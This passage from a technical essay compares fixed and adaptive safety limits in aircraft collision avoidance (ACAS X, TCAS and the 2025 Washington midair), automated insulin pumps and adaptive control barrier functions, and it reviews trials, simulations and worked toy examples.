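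The real ACAS X table is too large to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the method. Every 5 seconds, the light aircraft moves 100 feet closer with probability 1/4, moves 100 feet further away with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays where it is. After a "climb" advisory, the airliner's pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then gains 100 feet every 5 seconds until the aircraft pass. Passing 100 feet apart or less carries a penalty of 1,000, and issuing the advisory carries a penalty of 10.

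With 5 seconds left and 200 feet of separation, the chance of a near collision is one in four, so the expected cost is 250. An advisory would come too late to change that. With 10 seconds left and 300 feet, waiting costs a quarter of 250, or 62.5. A climb costs 10 and removes the risk, so the table entry is "climb". Continuing backwards gives this table:

| Separation | 25 s | 20 s | 15 s | 10 s | 5 s |
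|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| 400 ft | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| 300 ft | wait | climb | climb | climb | wait |
| 200 ft | climb | climb | climb | climb | wait |

At 25 seconds and 500 feet, waiting has an expected penalty of 1.25, against 10 for a climb, so the toy system stays silent and checks again 5 seconds later. The penalty for waiting is low because there will still be time to climb if the gap shrinks to 300 feet. The calculation includes that later opportunity, which a straight-line projection leaves out.

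But the quality of the table depends on the model behind it. Suppose the light aircraft is climbing at a steady 1,200 feet per minute, or 100 feet in every step. In the toy model, the probability of five such steps in a row is 1 in 1,024. The toy system waits until 15 seconds remain, when the gap is 300 feet, and after the pilot's delay the aircraft pass 200 feet apart. TCAS would order the climb at 25 seconds and, with the same pilot, leave 400 feet. The real ACAS X also uses vertical speed and would probably react sooner than the toy system. But its table also depends on a model, and a run of surprising encounters would not change the table.

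### How much safer is ACAS X?

Holland and colleagues tested both systems on the same millions of simulated encounters, generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. The number of near collisions with TCAS was 3.6% of the number with no system. With ACAS X it was 1.48%, a 59% reduction from TCAS. ACAS X also halved the number of near collisions caused by the advisories themselves.

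The team counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. The paper's abstract gives an alert rate 59% lower than TCAS's, but the results section gives 50%. Alerts that ordered a climb or descent fell by 28%. These disruptive alerts had been more common than with TCAS in the first three versions of the logic, so the designers had to add a penalty for large changes in vertical speed.

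Later comparisons found a similar drop in alerts but a smaller gain in safety. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and cut the alert rate by 65%. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) gives a safety benefit of 16% to 24% when pilots follow their advisories, with about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

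The studies tested different versions of ACAS X on different traffic. Holland and colleagues used an early version, before its first proof-of-concept flight test, and encounters modelled on US traffic. They also tuned the logic on the same kinds of encounters they used to score it, which tends to inflate the result. EUROCONTROL tested a later version on European radar data and compared it with TCAS version 7.1. Because TCAS already prevents most near collisions, small absolute changes also produce large percentage changes. In the 2013 study, the 59% reduction was a fall of only about two percentage points in the share of near collisions that remained.

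Assumptions about pilots matter at least as much. Real crews do not always comply with advisories, and when EUROCONTROL assumed that one of the two pilots ignored the advisory, the benefit of ACAS Xa rose to about 47%.

ACAS Xa uses better data than TCAS II, which makes it harder to compare their logic. Most aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity at least once per second, which is called ADS-B Out. Receiving these broadcasts is called ADS-B In. ACAS Xa uses both the broadcasts and transponder replies, whereas TCAS II uses only the replies. A comparison of the two complete systems therefore mixes the effect of the optimised table with the effect of better measurements. Holland and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both systems the same transponder data.

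EUROCONTROL's figure for the benefit ranges from 16% to 24%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcasts ADS-B. The higher figure seems likely to apply to aircraft that do, in which case about a third of the 24% benefit comes from the ADS-B data. ADS-B made no measurable difference in the runs with an unresponsive pilot, so the gain in those runs probably comes from the logic.

TCAS II remained slightly more effective than ACAS Xa's optimised table between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued resolution advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL found that the missing advisories all involved aircraft converging very slowly and that their absence did not reduce safety, but it recommended that training material warn pilots about them. Optimising for average performance can make some kinds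 of encounter worse.

### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. The controller had asked the crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac below the jet. The two aircraft collided over the river about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

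The jet carried TCAS II, and about 20 seconds before impact the crew heard its "Traffic, traffic" alert. The system issued no resolution advisory as the aircraft continued to converge, because the jet was descending below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that TCAS worked as designed and that the design could not prevent this collision.

The traffic advisory did not help the crew much because it gave no direction. One pilot would have had to look down at the display and then search outside, while both were busy lining up with a short runway in gusty wind. The helicopter was hard to see against the city lights, and from the cockpit it hardly seemed to move. Another airline crew flew the approach in a simulator with the same alert, and both pilots rated the workload intolerable. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving resolution advisories, and only one answered correctly.

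The cut-off dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. Engineers set it high enough to avoid this. Newer transponders, called Mode S, can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so these alerts can now be reduced without silencing the system, but the NTSB notes that nobody ever adjusted the altitudes.

A fixed limit can become obsolete even when the equipment works correctly, and routine operation gives little sign of it. TCAS gave no resolution advisories below 900 feet, whether or not that was still the right choice, and a crew that landed safely had no reason to report a missing alert. An adaptive controller would not necessarily have done better, since it too would have had few collisions to learn from. A periodic review of the reasons for the limit could have exposed the problem.

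### The other causes

The NTSB's findings on the probable cause of the accident concern how the airspace worked, not outdated alert limits. It lists the limitations of both aircraft's traffic alerting systems as a contributing factor, along with an unsustainable rate of arrivals and weak safety management in the Army and the FAA.

The FAA had published a helicopter route beneath the approach to runway 33, with only 75 feet of vertical clearance according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The FAA had no record of the annual reviews its own rules required for such routes. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. This practice had become so lax that the NTSB thought the helicopter's instructor had probably got into the habit of reporting traffic in sight before he had found it. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners under a heavy workload.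 AVweb's *NTSB: DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* adds that the Army had not told its pilots how far off their altimeters could be, and that the helicopter was flying above the route's published altitude.

Warning signs had appeared in radar data from 2018 to early 2025, which showed helicopters on the two river routes coming within 500 feet of airliners an average of 5.6 times a month. A resolution advisory would have been the last barrier after all the others had failed.

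### A fixed cut-off on top of an optimised table

The NTSB asked Lincoln Laboratory to simulate the accident with different collision avoidance systems. The laboratory ran each configuration at least 100 times with varying surveillance errors. It assumed that pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds. Because the simulation did not represent the size of the aircraft, it measured the risk of a near mid-air collision.

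With ACAS Xa as it stands, the crew would have received a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory, the advisory that mattered most. The NTSB's comparison of the systems lists the same low-altitude cut-offs for ACAS Xa as for TCAS II, so a fixed rule would have suppressed any resolution advisory from the new logic.

In the toy table, a cut-off that turns every entry into "wait" raises the expected cost from 1.25 to 10.7 at 25 seconds and 500 feet, and from 10 to 109 at 15 seconds and 300 feet. The optimised figures are lower because they assume the system can still act later, which the cut-off prevents.

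Lincoln Laboratory then lowered the cut-off for resolution advisories to 300 feet. Compared with TCAS II at its present limits, the risk fell by more than 65% with the old TCAS logic and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa. In this encounter, changing one number in the old system would have reduced the risk far more than installing the new system unchanged. The optimised logic reduced the risk further, but only when the lower cut-off allowed it to issue resolution advisories.

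These figures come from a single encounter and leave out the nuisance alerts that a lower cut-off would cause. Even with the present limits, ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. Airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Many of those passes were probably under visual separation, and a climb instruction on final approach would mean abandoning the landing. The NTSB suggests that the low alert rate of ACAS X may make a lower cut-off tolerable. However, the reductions of about 60% come from systems that issue no resolution advisories near the ground, so they are weak evidence about what would happen at those heights.

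The helicopter carried no TCAS. In another set of runs, Lincoln Laboratory equipped it with a draft version of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, and left the jet's system and cut-offs unchanged. The risk fell by more than 50%.

The NTSB's best-known figures come from a different simulation. Its own investigators modelled a cockpit traffic display that uses ADS-B In. They found that it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". Such a display gives no instructions to climb or descend, and this result is not evidence about the optimised table. No certified product of this kind was available for that type of jet at the time.

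### Slow replacement

Standards bodies completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no airline was flying with it when the NTSB issued its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit the system before they could certify it for Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

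The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must carry TCAS (A-26-32) and on existing ones (A-26-33). Neither change would have produced a resolution advisory over the Potomac unless the cut-off had also been lowered. The NTSB therefore also recommended that the FAA evaluate lower cut-offs for ACAS Xa (A-26-34) and, if the evaluation shows they are safe, require them on all these aircraft (A-26-35).

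The FAA's first formal responses appeared in May 2026. According to The Air Current, the agency said it would update the collision avoidance standards and might revise the alert altitudes, but it did not commit to requiring ACAS X on new or existing aircraft. The FAA's next update is due by 31 May 2027. In September the NTSB classed 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable. In its public comment, the NTSB singled out the recommendation on ADS-B In, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

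Congress has been considering competing House and Senate bills. The House's ALERT Act would order a study of whether lower cut-offs are feasible, which the NTSB says falls short of its recommendations. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that at the end of July 2026 the board was still urging lawmakers to reconcile the two bills.

After the collision, the committee that writes the US standards set up a team to consider changing the low-altitude alerts. To support that work, NASA asked pilots what they thought of lower ACAS Xa thresholds near airports and published preliminary results in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*.

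## Insulin pumps with a fixed cut-off and pumps that adapt the dose

Researchers have tested fixed and adaptive insulin pump designs on people in randomised trials, whereas most of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulated encounters.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that infuses it under the skin. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A complete lack of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which in severe cases leads to a seizure or coma. Urakami (2020), in *Severe Hypoglycemia*, cites studies in which hypoglycaemia accounted for 4% to 10% of deaths among children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes.

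The safety condition is therefore a glucose floor, usually 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). No pump keeps everyone above it all the time. In most of the trials below, people spent 1% to 5% of the time under the floor, or about 15 to 70 minutes a day. A short dip is rarely dangerous, but Urakami reports that seizures can follow when a low goes unnoticed for more than two to four hours, and that sleep weakens the body's hormonal defences against low glucose. The trials mostly measure the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL, so even a good result is a soft guarantee that allows some time under the floor.

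### Insulin already delivered

An insulin pump is what engineers would call a one-sided actuator, because it can stop giving insulin but cannot remove what it has already given. It is also slow, because insulin under the skin keeps working for hours. One current pump, the MiniMed 780G, lets users set this "active insulin time" from two to eight hours, according to Bassi, Franzone and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*.

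In a hypothetical case, glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute and keeps falling at that rate for 20 minutes after the pump stops delivering insulin. If the pump stops when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL, glucose falls to 50. A pump that stops when it predicts glucose will reach 70 within 30 minutes would stop at 100, and glucose would fall to 80.

Raising the fixed cut-off to 90 would also keep glucose from falling below the floor here. But the pump would then stop even when glucose was steady at 88, a safe level, and glucose would rise afterwards. The higher cut-off would also fail if glucose fell twice as fast, because glucose would drop by another 40 after the pump stopped, reaching 50. In that case, the predictive pump would stop at 130 and glucose would end at 90. The predictive pump can still let glucose fall too low if insulin keeps acting beyond the period the forecast covers. If glucose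 keeps falling by 1 per minute for 45 minutes after the pump stops at 100, it reaches 55.

A better check counts the insulin that is still active. Let G be the current glucose, I the units of active insulin beyond what the body needs to hold glucose steady, and S the fall in glucose that each unit causes. Leaving out food and exercise, the margin above the floor is

h = G − S·I − 70

If S is 40 and G is 120, one unit of excess insulin gives a margin of 10, and glucose will settle at 80. Two units give a margin of −30, and glucose will fall to 40 whatever the pump does. The sensor shows 120 in both cases. While the pump is stopped, G falls as I runs out but h stays constant, so the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set in this simple model.

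A pump can safely stop delivering insulin only for a while, because a person left without insulin will eventually develop ketoacidosis. Only sugar or the hormone glucagon can raise glucose quickly. Researchers have built pumps that deliver both insulin and glucagon, but Bassi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these had not consistently outperformed insulin-only systems and that clinics did not yet use them.

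### Four designs

The simplest automated pump infuses insulin at a programmed background (basal) rate while a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. When the reading falls to a fixed cut-off, the pump stops the basal insulin. It resumes when glucose has recovered, and some models limit the pause to two hours.

Predictive suspension projects the recent glucose trend forward and stops the insulin when the forecast reaches the cut-off. It is a context-dependent policy because its response depends on how fast glucose is falling. Like threshold suspension, it can only reduce the programmed dose.

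A hybrid closed-loop pump can increase insulin delivery as well as reduce or stop it. "Hybrid" means that the user still has to tell the pump about meals. Tandem's Control-IQ, as Bassi and colleagues describe it, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, taking into account the insulin still active in the body. It raises or lowers the basal rate to match the forecast and stops insulin if it predicts a value below 70 mg/dL. If glucose is above 180 mg/dL, it can give a correction dose, at most once an hour. Before eating, the user enters the grams of carbohydrate, and the pump calculates a meal dose. The dose changes throughout the day, but the calculation starts from settings that the user or clinic entered, such as how much one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose.

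The fourth design uses online adaptation, adjusting such settings itself over several days. The MiniMed 780G recalculates the user's basal rate and sensitivity to insulin from the previous five to seven days of data. An algorithm from the University of Cambridge, now sold as CamAPS FX, identifies the times of day when a person consistently needs more or less insulin.

The iLet bionic pancreas needs only the user's body weight to start. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, explain that users announce a meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and choose "usual for me", "more" or "less" instead of counting carbohydrates. The pump immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal will need and continues to adapt its estimates. Users can shift the glucose target slightly, but they cannot set or change a dose.

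### How much suspension achieves

Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, reviewed 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension with 1,130 participants. The studies lasted from two weeks to a year, and ten were randomised. In the largest trial, 247 people used either a threshold-suspend pump or an ordinary pump with a sensor for three months. Hypoglycaemia improved significantly in every trial that had it as the main outcome.

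The total of 1,130 seems to count 81 children twice, once in a trial and once in a later analysis of the same trial, so the number of separate people is probably nearer 1,050. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and supported three others in kind. Still, the results all agree in direction, and the simple mechanism makes them easy to believe.

The most useful comparison of predictive suspension and a hybrid closed loop is the AIDE T1D trial. Both ran on the same Tandem pump model, according to the trial's registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Automated Insulin Delivery in Elderly With Type 1 Diabetes (AIDE T1D)*. In the trial, 82 people aged 65 and over used three systems for 12 weeks each, in random order: predictive suspension, a hybrid closed loop, and a pump with a sensor but no automation. Before the trial, all participants had spent at least 1.5% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL,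 so there was room to reduce it.

Time below 70 mg/dL averaged 2.57% (about 37 minutes a day) with the plain pump, 1.67% (about 24 minutes) with predictive suspension and 1.58% (about 23 minutes) with the closed loop. Suspension alone achieved roughly nine-tenths of the closed loop's reduction. Washington State University's *New Tech for Managing Type 1 Diabetes is Effective for Older Adults* reports that both automated systems significantly reduced lows compared with the plain pump. The closed loop also increased time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) by 8.9 percentage points, or more than two hours a day.

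Lunati, Morpurgo and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Close-Loop Systems Versus Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy*, found a pattern similar to the trial's among 136 adults at a clinic in Milan. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.35% with plain pumps, 0.45% with suspension and 0.18% with closed loop, and the last two did not differ significantly. Time in range was 59%, 62% and 71%, respectively. The study did not randomly assign patients to pumps, so its evidence is weaker than the trial's.

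EMJ's *Automated Insulin Systems Safe and Effective for Older Adults* reports that systems whose only automatic action is to suspend insulin delivery have been discontinued in the United States in favour of closed-loop systems.

### Time in range and time below the floor

Two trials of the Cambridge algorithm compared closed loop with less automated pumps. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017, *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery*) studied adults whose diabetes was already well controlled. Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues (2018, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*) studied children and adults whose control was worse. Russell and colleagues ran the trial meant to support approval of the iLet. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2024, *Three months use of Hybrid Closed Loop Systems improves glycated hemoglobin levels*) combined nine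 randomised trials in children and adolescents.

| Study | Participants | Duration | Comparator | Time in range | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bally and colleagues | 29 | 4 weeks on each treatment | Usual pump | +10.5 points | Down by half |
| Tauschmann and colleagues | 86 | 12 weeks | Pump and sensor, suspension off | +10.8 points | −0.83 points |
| Russell and colleagues | 326 | 13 weeks | Usual care with a sensor | +11 points | −0.1 points, not significant |
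| Wang and colleagues | 927 | At least 12 weeks | Pumps without closed loop | +10.0 points | −0.22 points, not significant |

Time in range consistently rises by 10 or 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. The effect on time below 70 mg/dL varies much more, and the comparator seems to explain a good part of that variation.

In the trial by Tauschmann and colleagues, the control group's pumps could suspend insulin, but the researchers told participants to leave this feature off. The closed-loop group had threshold suspension on throughout, so some of the 0.83-point reduction may come from the fixed cut-off. Bally and colleagues hid the study sensor's readings during the control period, and only 11 of the 29 participants used their own glucose sensor as part of their usual care. For the others, the comparison combines the benefit of the algorithm with that of having a sensor.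 In the iLet trial, by contrast, 30% of the control group already used a hybrid closed loop, and the reduction almost disappeared.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the largest effect. The trial randomised 252 people for six months to a MiniMed closed loop or to continued injections, with or without a sensor. Closed loop cut time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points in people whose average glucose was reasonably controlled at the start and by 3.6 points in the rest, about an hour a day. Injected long-acting insulin cannot be switched off during the night, so any pump that suspends insulin would probably have achieved much of this reduction. The algorithm dates from 2016, and some of the authors work for Medtronic, the pump's maker.

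Wang and colleagues found that closed loop changed the time children spent below 70 mg/dL by between −0.71 and +0.28 percentage points, or from about 10 minutes a day less to 4 minutes more. A small benefit is therefore possible. Wang and colleagues calculate that their analysis had less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect on hypoglycaemia. The true sample is also smaller than 927, because crossover participants count twice and two of the nine entries appear to be a trial and its extension. But a large reduction in lows, like the one Jendle and colleagues saw, would have shown up.

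Severe hypoglycaemia is rarer still, but it was more common on closed loop than in the control groups in both the meta-analysis and the iLet trial. In the meta-analysis, it affected 14 of 545 children on closed loop and 4 of 382 in the control groups. The iLet trial recorded 10 episodes among 219 users and 3 among 107 controls, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. Chance could easily explain both differences, but these studies provide no evidence that closed loop prevents the most dangerous events.

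The flat results can be read more favourably. Adding insulin lowers average glucose and brings people closer to the lower limit, so with a cruder controller they would cross it more often. Among iLet users, average glucose fell from 187 to 164 mg/dL, while median time below 70 mg/dL rose from 1.5% to 1.8%. In the control group, it rose from 1.4% to 1.8% with a much smaller fall in average glucose. On this reading, the adaptive pump used its better information to keep glucose closer to the limit at about the same risk. This benefits health, since high glucose does the long-term damage, but it is a gain in performance rather than in protection against lows. A designer could have used the same information to reduce the lows while keeping average glucose where it was.

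Later reviews mostly fit this pattern. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, covered seven trials with 624 patients and did find less time below 70. Time in range rose most at night, by 18 points. Wang and colleagues also found a bigger gain at night (19 points) than by day (6 points), presumably because patients aren't eating then. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 adults who had type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. Time at normal glucose levels rose by 22 points, almost entirely because time with high glucose fell.

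Most of these trials lasted six months or less, which is short for a controller that might drift. *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Criego, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) has the longest follow-up here, covering 224 users of the Omnipod 5 for up to two years. Children's time in range rose from 52% to 68% in the first three months and then averaged 66%, while their time below 70 mg/dL did not change significantly. In adolescents and adults, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.9% to 1.3% and then rose slightly to 1.5%. The study found no sign of the gradual instability that can develop in adaptive flight controllers. But it had no control group, and staff adjusted some pumps' settings at visits, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the algorithm.

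### Fixed limits inside adaptive pumps

All the adaptive pumps in these trials keep some fixed rules. The Cambridge system that Bally and colleagues tested capped the infusion rate and stopped insulin whenever the sensor read 77 mg/dL or lower, or glucose was falling fast. Its algorithm ran on a smartphone, which can lose its connection or run out of battery. In the later trial by Tauschmann and colleagues, the pump itself could suspend insulin at a glucose threshold even when the phone was out of range. Control-IQ has a separate safety module that can limit insulin at any time. These pumps follow the familiar arrangement of a nominal controller, a safety filter and a fallback.

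The right fallback depends on what has failed. If the sensor works and glucose is low, the pump should stop delivering insulin. If the sensor has failed, stopping could leave the person without insulin for hours, so the Cambridge system sounded an alarm and returned to the person's usual basal rate within 30 to 60 minutes. That rate may be wrong for that hour, but the person has used it before.

Other limits detect problems with the adaptive part. The MiniMed 780G leaves automatic mode after seven hours at its maximum basal dose, after three to six hours at its minimum, or after more than four hours without a sensor signal. If seven hours at the maximum dose have not lowered glucose, the insulin may not be reaching the body or the sensor may be reading too high. In manual mode, the pump falls back on the older design, which uses programmed rates with predictive suspension.

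Fixed limits can also keep a pump from giving enough insulin. Two children in the iLet trial had long periods of high glucose while the pump was already giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed. Their doctors prescribed long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump.

### How the pumps fail

A falsely high sensor reading is more dangerous with a closed loop than with a pump that can only suspend insulin. Suppose true glucose is 80 mg/dL and the sensor shows 190. The suspend-only pump continues at its programmed rate, roughly as it would without a sensor. The closed loop may add a correction dose even though the person's glucose is already close to the lower limit. This ability to add insulin also produces the closed loop's gains in time in range. A falsely low reading makes both designs withhold insulin that the person needs. Bally and colleagues had participants check the sensor against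 a finger-prick test before breakfast and the evening meal, and recalibrate it if it read more than 54 mg/dL too high.

If a pump learns from meal entries, wrong entries can lead to harmful doses at later meals. Suppose a pump moves its estimate for a "usual" lunch one-fifth of the way towards the insulin that each lunch turned out to need. The estimate starts at 6 units, which is correct for the user's normal lunch. For five days the user eats larger lunches that need 10 units but still announces them as "usual", and the estimate rises to 8.7 units. On the sixth day the user eats a normal lunch, and the pump immediately gives 75% of the estimate, or 6.5 units. That is more than the whole meal needs, and the pump cannot remove insulin once it has delivered it.

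With a fixed carbohydrate ratio, a wrong entry affects only one dose. If the user forgets to enter a meal, glucose rises and the closed loop delivers extra insulin. A user who then enters the meal late may receive insulin for it twice. If the user often doesn't enter meals, a learning pump may also treat the extra insulin as part of the person's background need and give too much on a day without the meal. The published trials do not separately measure how often any of this happens.

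Hardware faults mostly cause high glucose. The most common fault is a failed infusion set, the thin tube that carries insulin under the skin. Such a failure caused the one case of ketoacidosis in the trial by Tauschmann and colleagues. Russell and colleagues recorded 214 episodes of high glucose in the iLet group and 2 in the control group, and attributed nearly all of the iLet episodes to infusion sets. The difference is misleading because the protocol required staff to report these failures only for iLet users. The iLet group spent less time with high glucose than the control group.

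A blocked tube can also make the pump learn the wrong dose. The pump records a large dose and little change in glucose, as it would if the user had become less sensitive to insulin. Adaptive flight controllers make the same mistake when a control surface is at its limit and the error persists. If the pump raises its estimate of how much insulin the user needs and the user then fits a new tube, the next doses may be too large. A carefully designed pump would stop updating its estimate whenever it detected signs of a blockage.

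An algorithm can protect users only while it is running. In the trial by Jendle and colleagues, participants who started with poorer glucose control spent 78% of the time in closed loop, compared with 85% for the others. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis in which one person had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

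### Changing the algorithm after approval

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to an approved medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application.

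In its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, set out how they will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The device must stay within its intended use. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one patient to another.

A pump maker might use a plan to retrain its glucose forecasts on new data, provided every new version passes the same tests for missed lows and needless suspensions. The plan would then limit changes to the whole algorithm, much as bounds limit changes to an adaptive parameter. A change outside the plan, such as removing the maximum dose, would still need FDA approval.

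The iLet, by contrast, learns daily and changes each user's doses, but its learning rule stays the same and was already part of the device that the FDA cleared in 2023. The regulator can examine that rule once, but no trial can include every history the rule might learn from, such as a week in which a user announces lunches incorrectly.

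## Barrier functions that estimate unknown parameters

Unlike a trial, a mathematical proof can cover every history a controller might learn from, provided the designer has correctly described what may happen. Since 2019, control theorists have proved such results for adaptive barrier functions, which maintain a hard safety guarantee while the controller is still estimating how its own system moves. The evidence is mostly proofs and simulations, plus some flights by a 38-gram drone.

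### A robot, a wall and an unknown drift

A robot moves along a line towards a wall at x = 10 metres. Its speed is

dx/dt = θ + u

Here u is the speed that the controller commands and θ is a steady drift, perhaps from wind. The true drift is 0.5 m/s, but the controller is not given this value. The barrier function is the remaining distance, h = 10 − x. With α = 1, the barrier condition lets h shrink at no more than h metres per second, so θ + u must not exceed 10 − x.

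The filter therefore needs a value for θ. If it uses an upper limit θ_max, it allows commands up to u = 10 − x − θ_max. Suppose the nominal controller always pushes towards the wall as hard as the filter permits. The robot then comes to rest where its speed is zero, at

x = 10 + θ − θ_max

A filter that always assumes the worst case, θ_max = 2, stops the robot at 8.5 metres. If the filter has learned that θ is at most 0.6, the robot stops at 9.9 metres and gains 1.4 metres of usable space. If it has wrongly learned that θ is at most 0.3, the robot ends at 10.2 metres, past the wall.

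An ordinary estimate cannot simply replace the limit, because it may err in either direction and, as with the braking car, an error in the unsafe direction breaks the invariant.

### What the initial error costs

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, found a way to use such an estimate safely. They consider systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

The designer knows the functions f, F and g but not the constants θ. In the wall example, f = 0 and F = g = 1.

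Their proof uses a second margin, H, which subtracts a charge for the error in the estimate θ̂:

H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

The gain γ sets how fast the estimate changes. If H starts at zero or above and never decreases, then h cannot become negative, because h is always at least as large as H. The controller cannot compute H without knowing θ. But it can control how H changes. For the wall,

dH/dt = −(θ + u) + (θ − θ̂)(dθ̂/dt)/γ

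If the estimate follows the rule dθ̂/dt = γ, the unknown θ cancels and leaves

dH/dt = −(θ̂ + u)

The controller knows both terms on the right, and any command with u ≤ −θ̂ keeps H from decreasing. In general, the update law and the condition on the command are

dθ̂/dt = −Γ [(∂h/∂x) F(x)]ᵀ

(∂h/∂x) [f(x) + F(x)θ̂ + g(x)u] ≥ 0

where Γ is a matrix of gains. (The condition has a further correction term if h itself depends on the estimate.)

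H must also start at zero or above. If the initial error is at most c, this requires a gain of at least c²/(2h), where h is the starting distance. Suppose the robot starts at x = 0 with an estimate of zero, and the designer knows that the drift lies between 0 and 2. The gain must then be at least 4/20, or 0.2. In the worst case, θ = 2, the robot moves at 2 − 0.2t metres per second. It slows as the estimate improves and stops at the wall after 10 seconds. With half the gain, it would stop at 20 metres. The designer must therefore allow in advance for the distance the robot travels while its estimate is wrong.

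When the true drift is 0.5, the same rule is far too cautious. The robot advances about 60 centimetres and turns back after 2.5 seconds. The estimate keeps rising past the true value, which moves the robot further and further from the wall.

The method is cautious because it never lets H decrease, whereas an ordinary barrier condition lets the margin shrink gradually. Taylor and Ames show that restoring the usual allowance, −αh, does not work, because h can be larger than H and an allowance proportional to h can then push H below zero. For the same drifting system with a limit on each side, they prove that a controller satisfying the relaxed condition eventually makes the system oscillate and repeatedly cross the limits.

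A barrier function can be made flat away from the boundary of the safe set, so that the parameter estimate changes only close to the boundary. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, found that this can make the control command chatter, because the barrier condition switches on and off at the edge of the flat region.

### A margin for the largest possible error

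Lopez and colleagues replace the unknown error with the largest error possible, E, and turn it into a margin:

m = E²/(2γ)

(∂h/∂x) [f(x) + F(x)θ̂ + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h − m)

The update law stays the same. (With several parameters, m = ½EᵀΓ⁻¹E. Lopez and colleagues give the unknown term the opposite sign.) The margin m is at least as large as the amount subtracted from h for the actual error, so h − m is never larger than H, and H can shrink at the permitted rate without becoming negative.

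With γ = 2 and a drift between 0 and 2, the margin is 1 metre. If the robot starts exactly 1 metre from the wall, with a true drift of 2 and an estimate of zero, it drifts to within about 39 centimetres of the wall before the estimate has risen enough for the controller to push it back. Lopez and colleagues state that the system stays outside the margin, but in this example the robot enters it. Their proof supports the weaker claim that the robot never crosses the wall.

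A gain of 20 would cut the margin to 10 centimetres. But Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation has well-known side effects, which the X-15's pilots also experienced.

In the wall example, this method does worse than a fixed worst-case assumption. The update law never lowers the estimate, which rises until projection stops it at the upper limit of 2. With the 1-metre margin as well, the robot rests at 7.5 metres instead of 8.5. The estimate rises because the law moves it in whichever direction makes the proof work, whether or not this brings it closer to the true drift.

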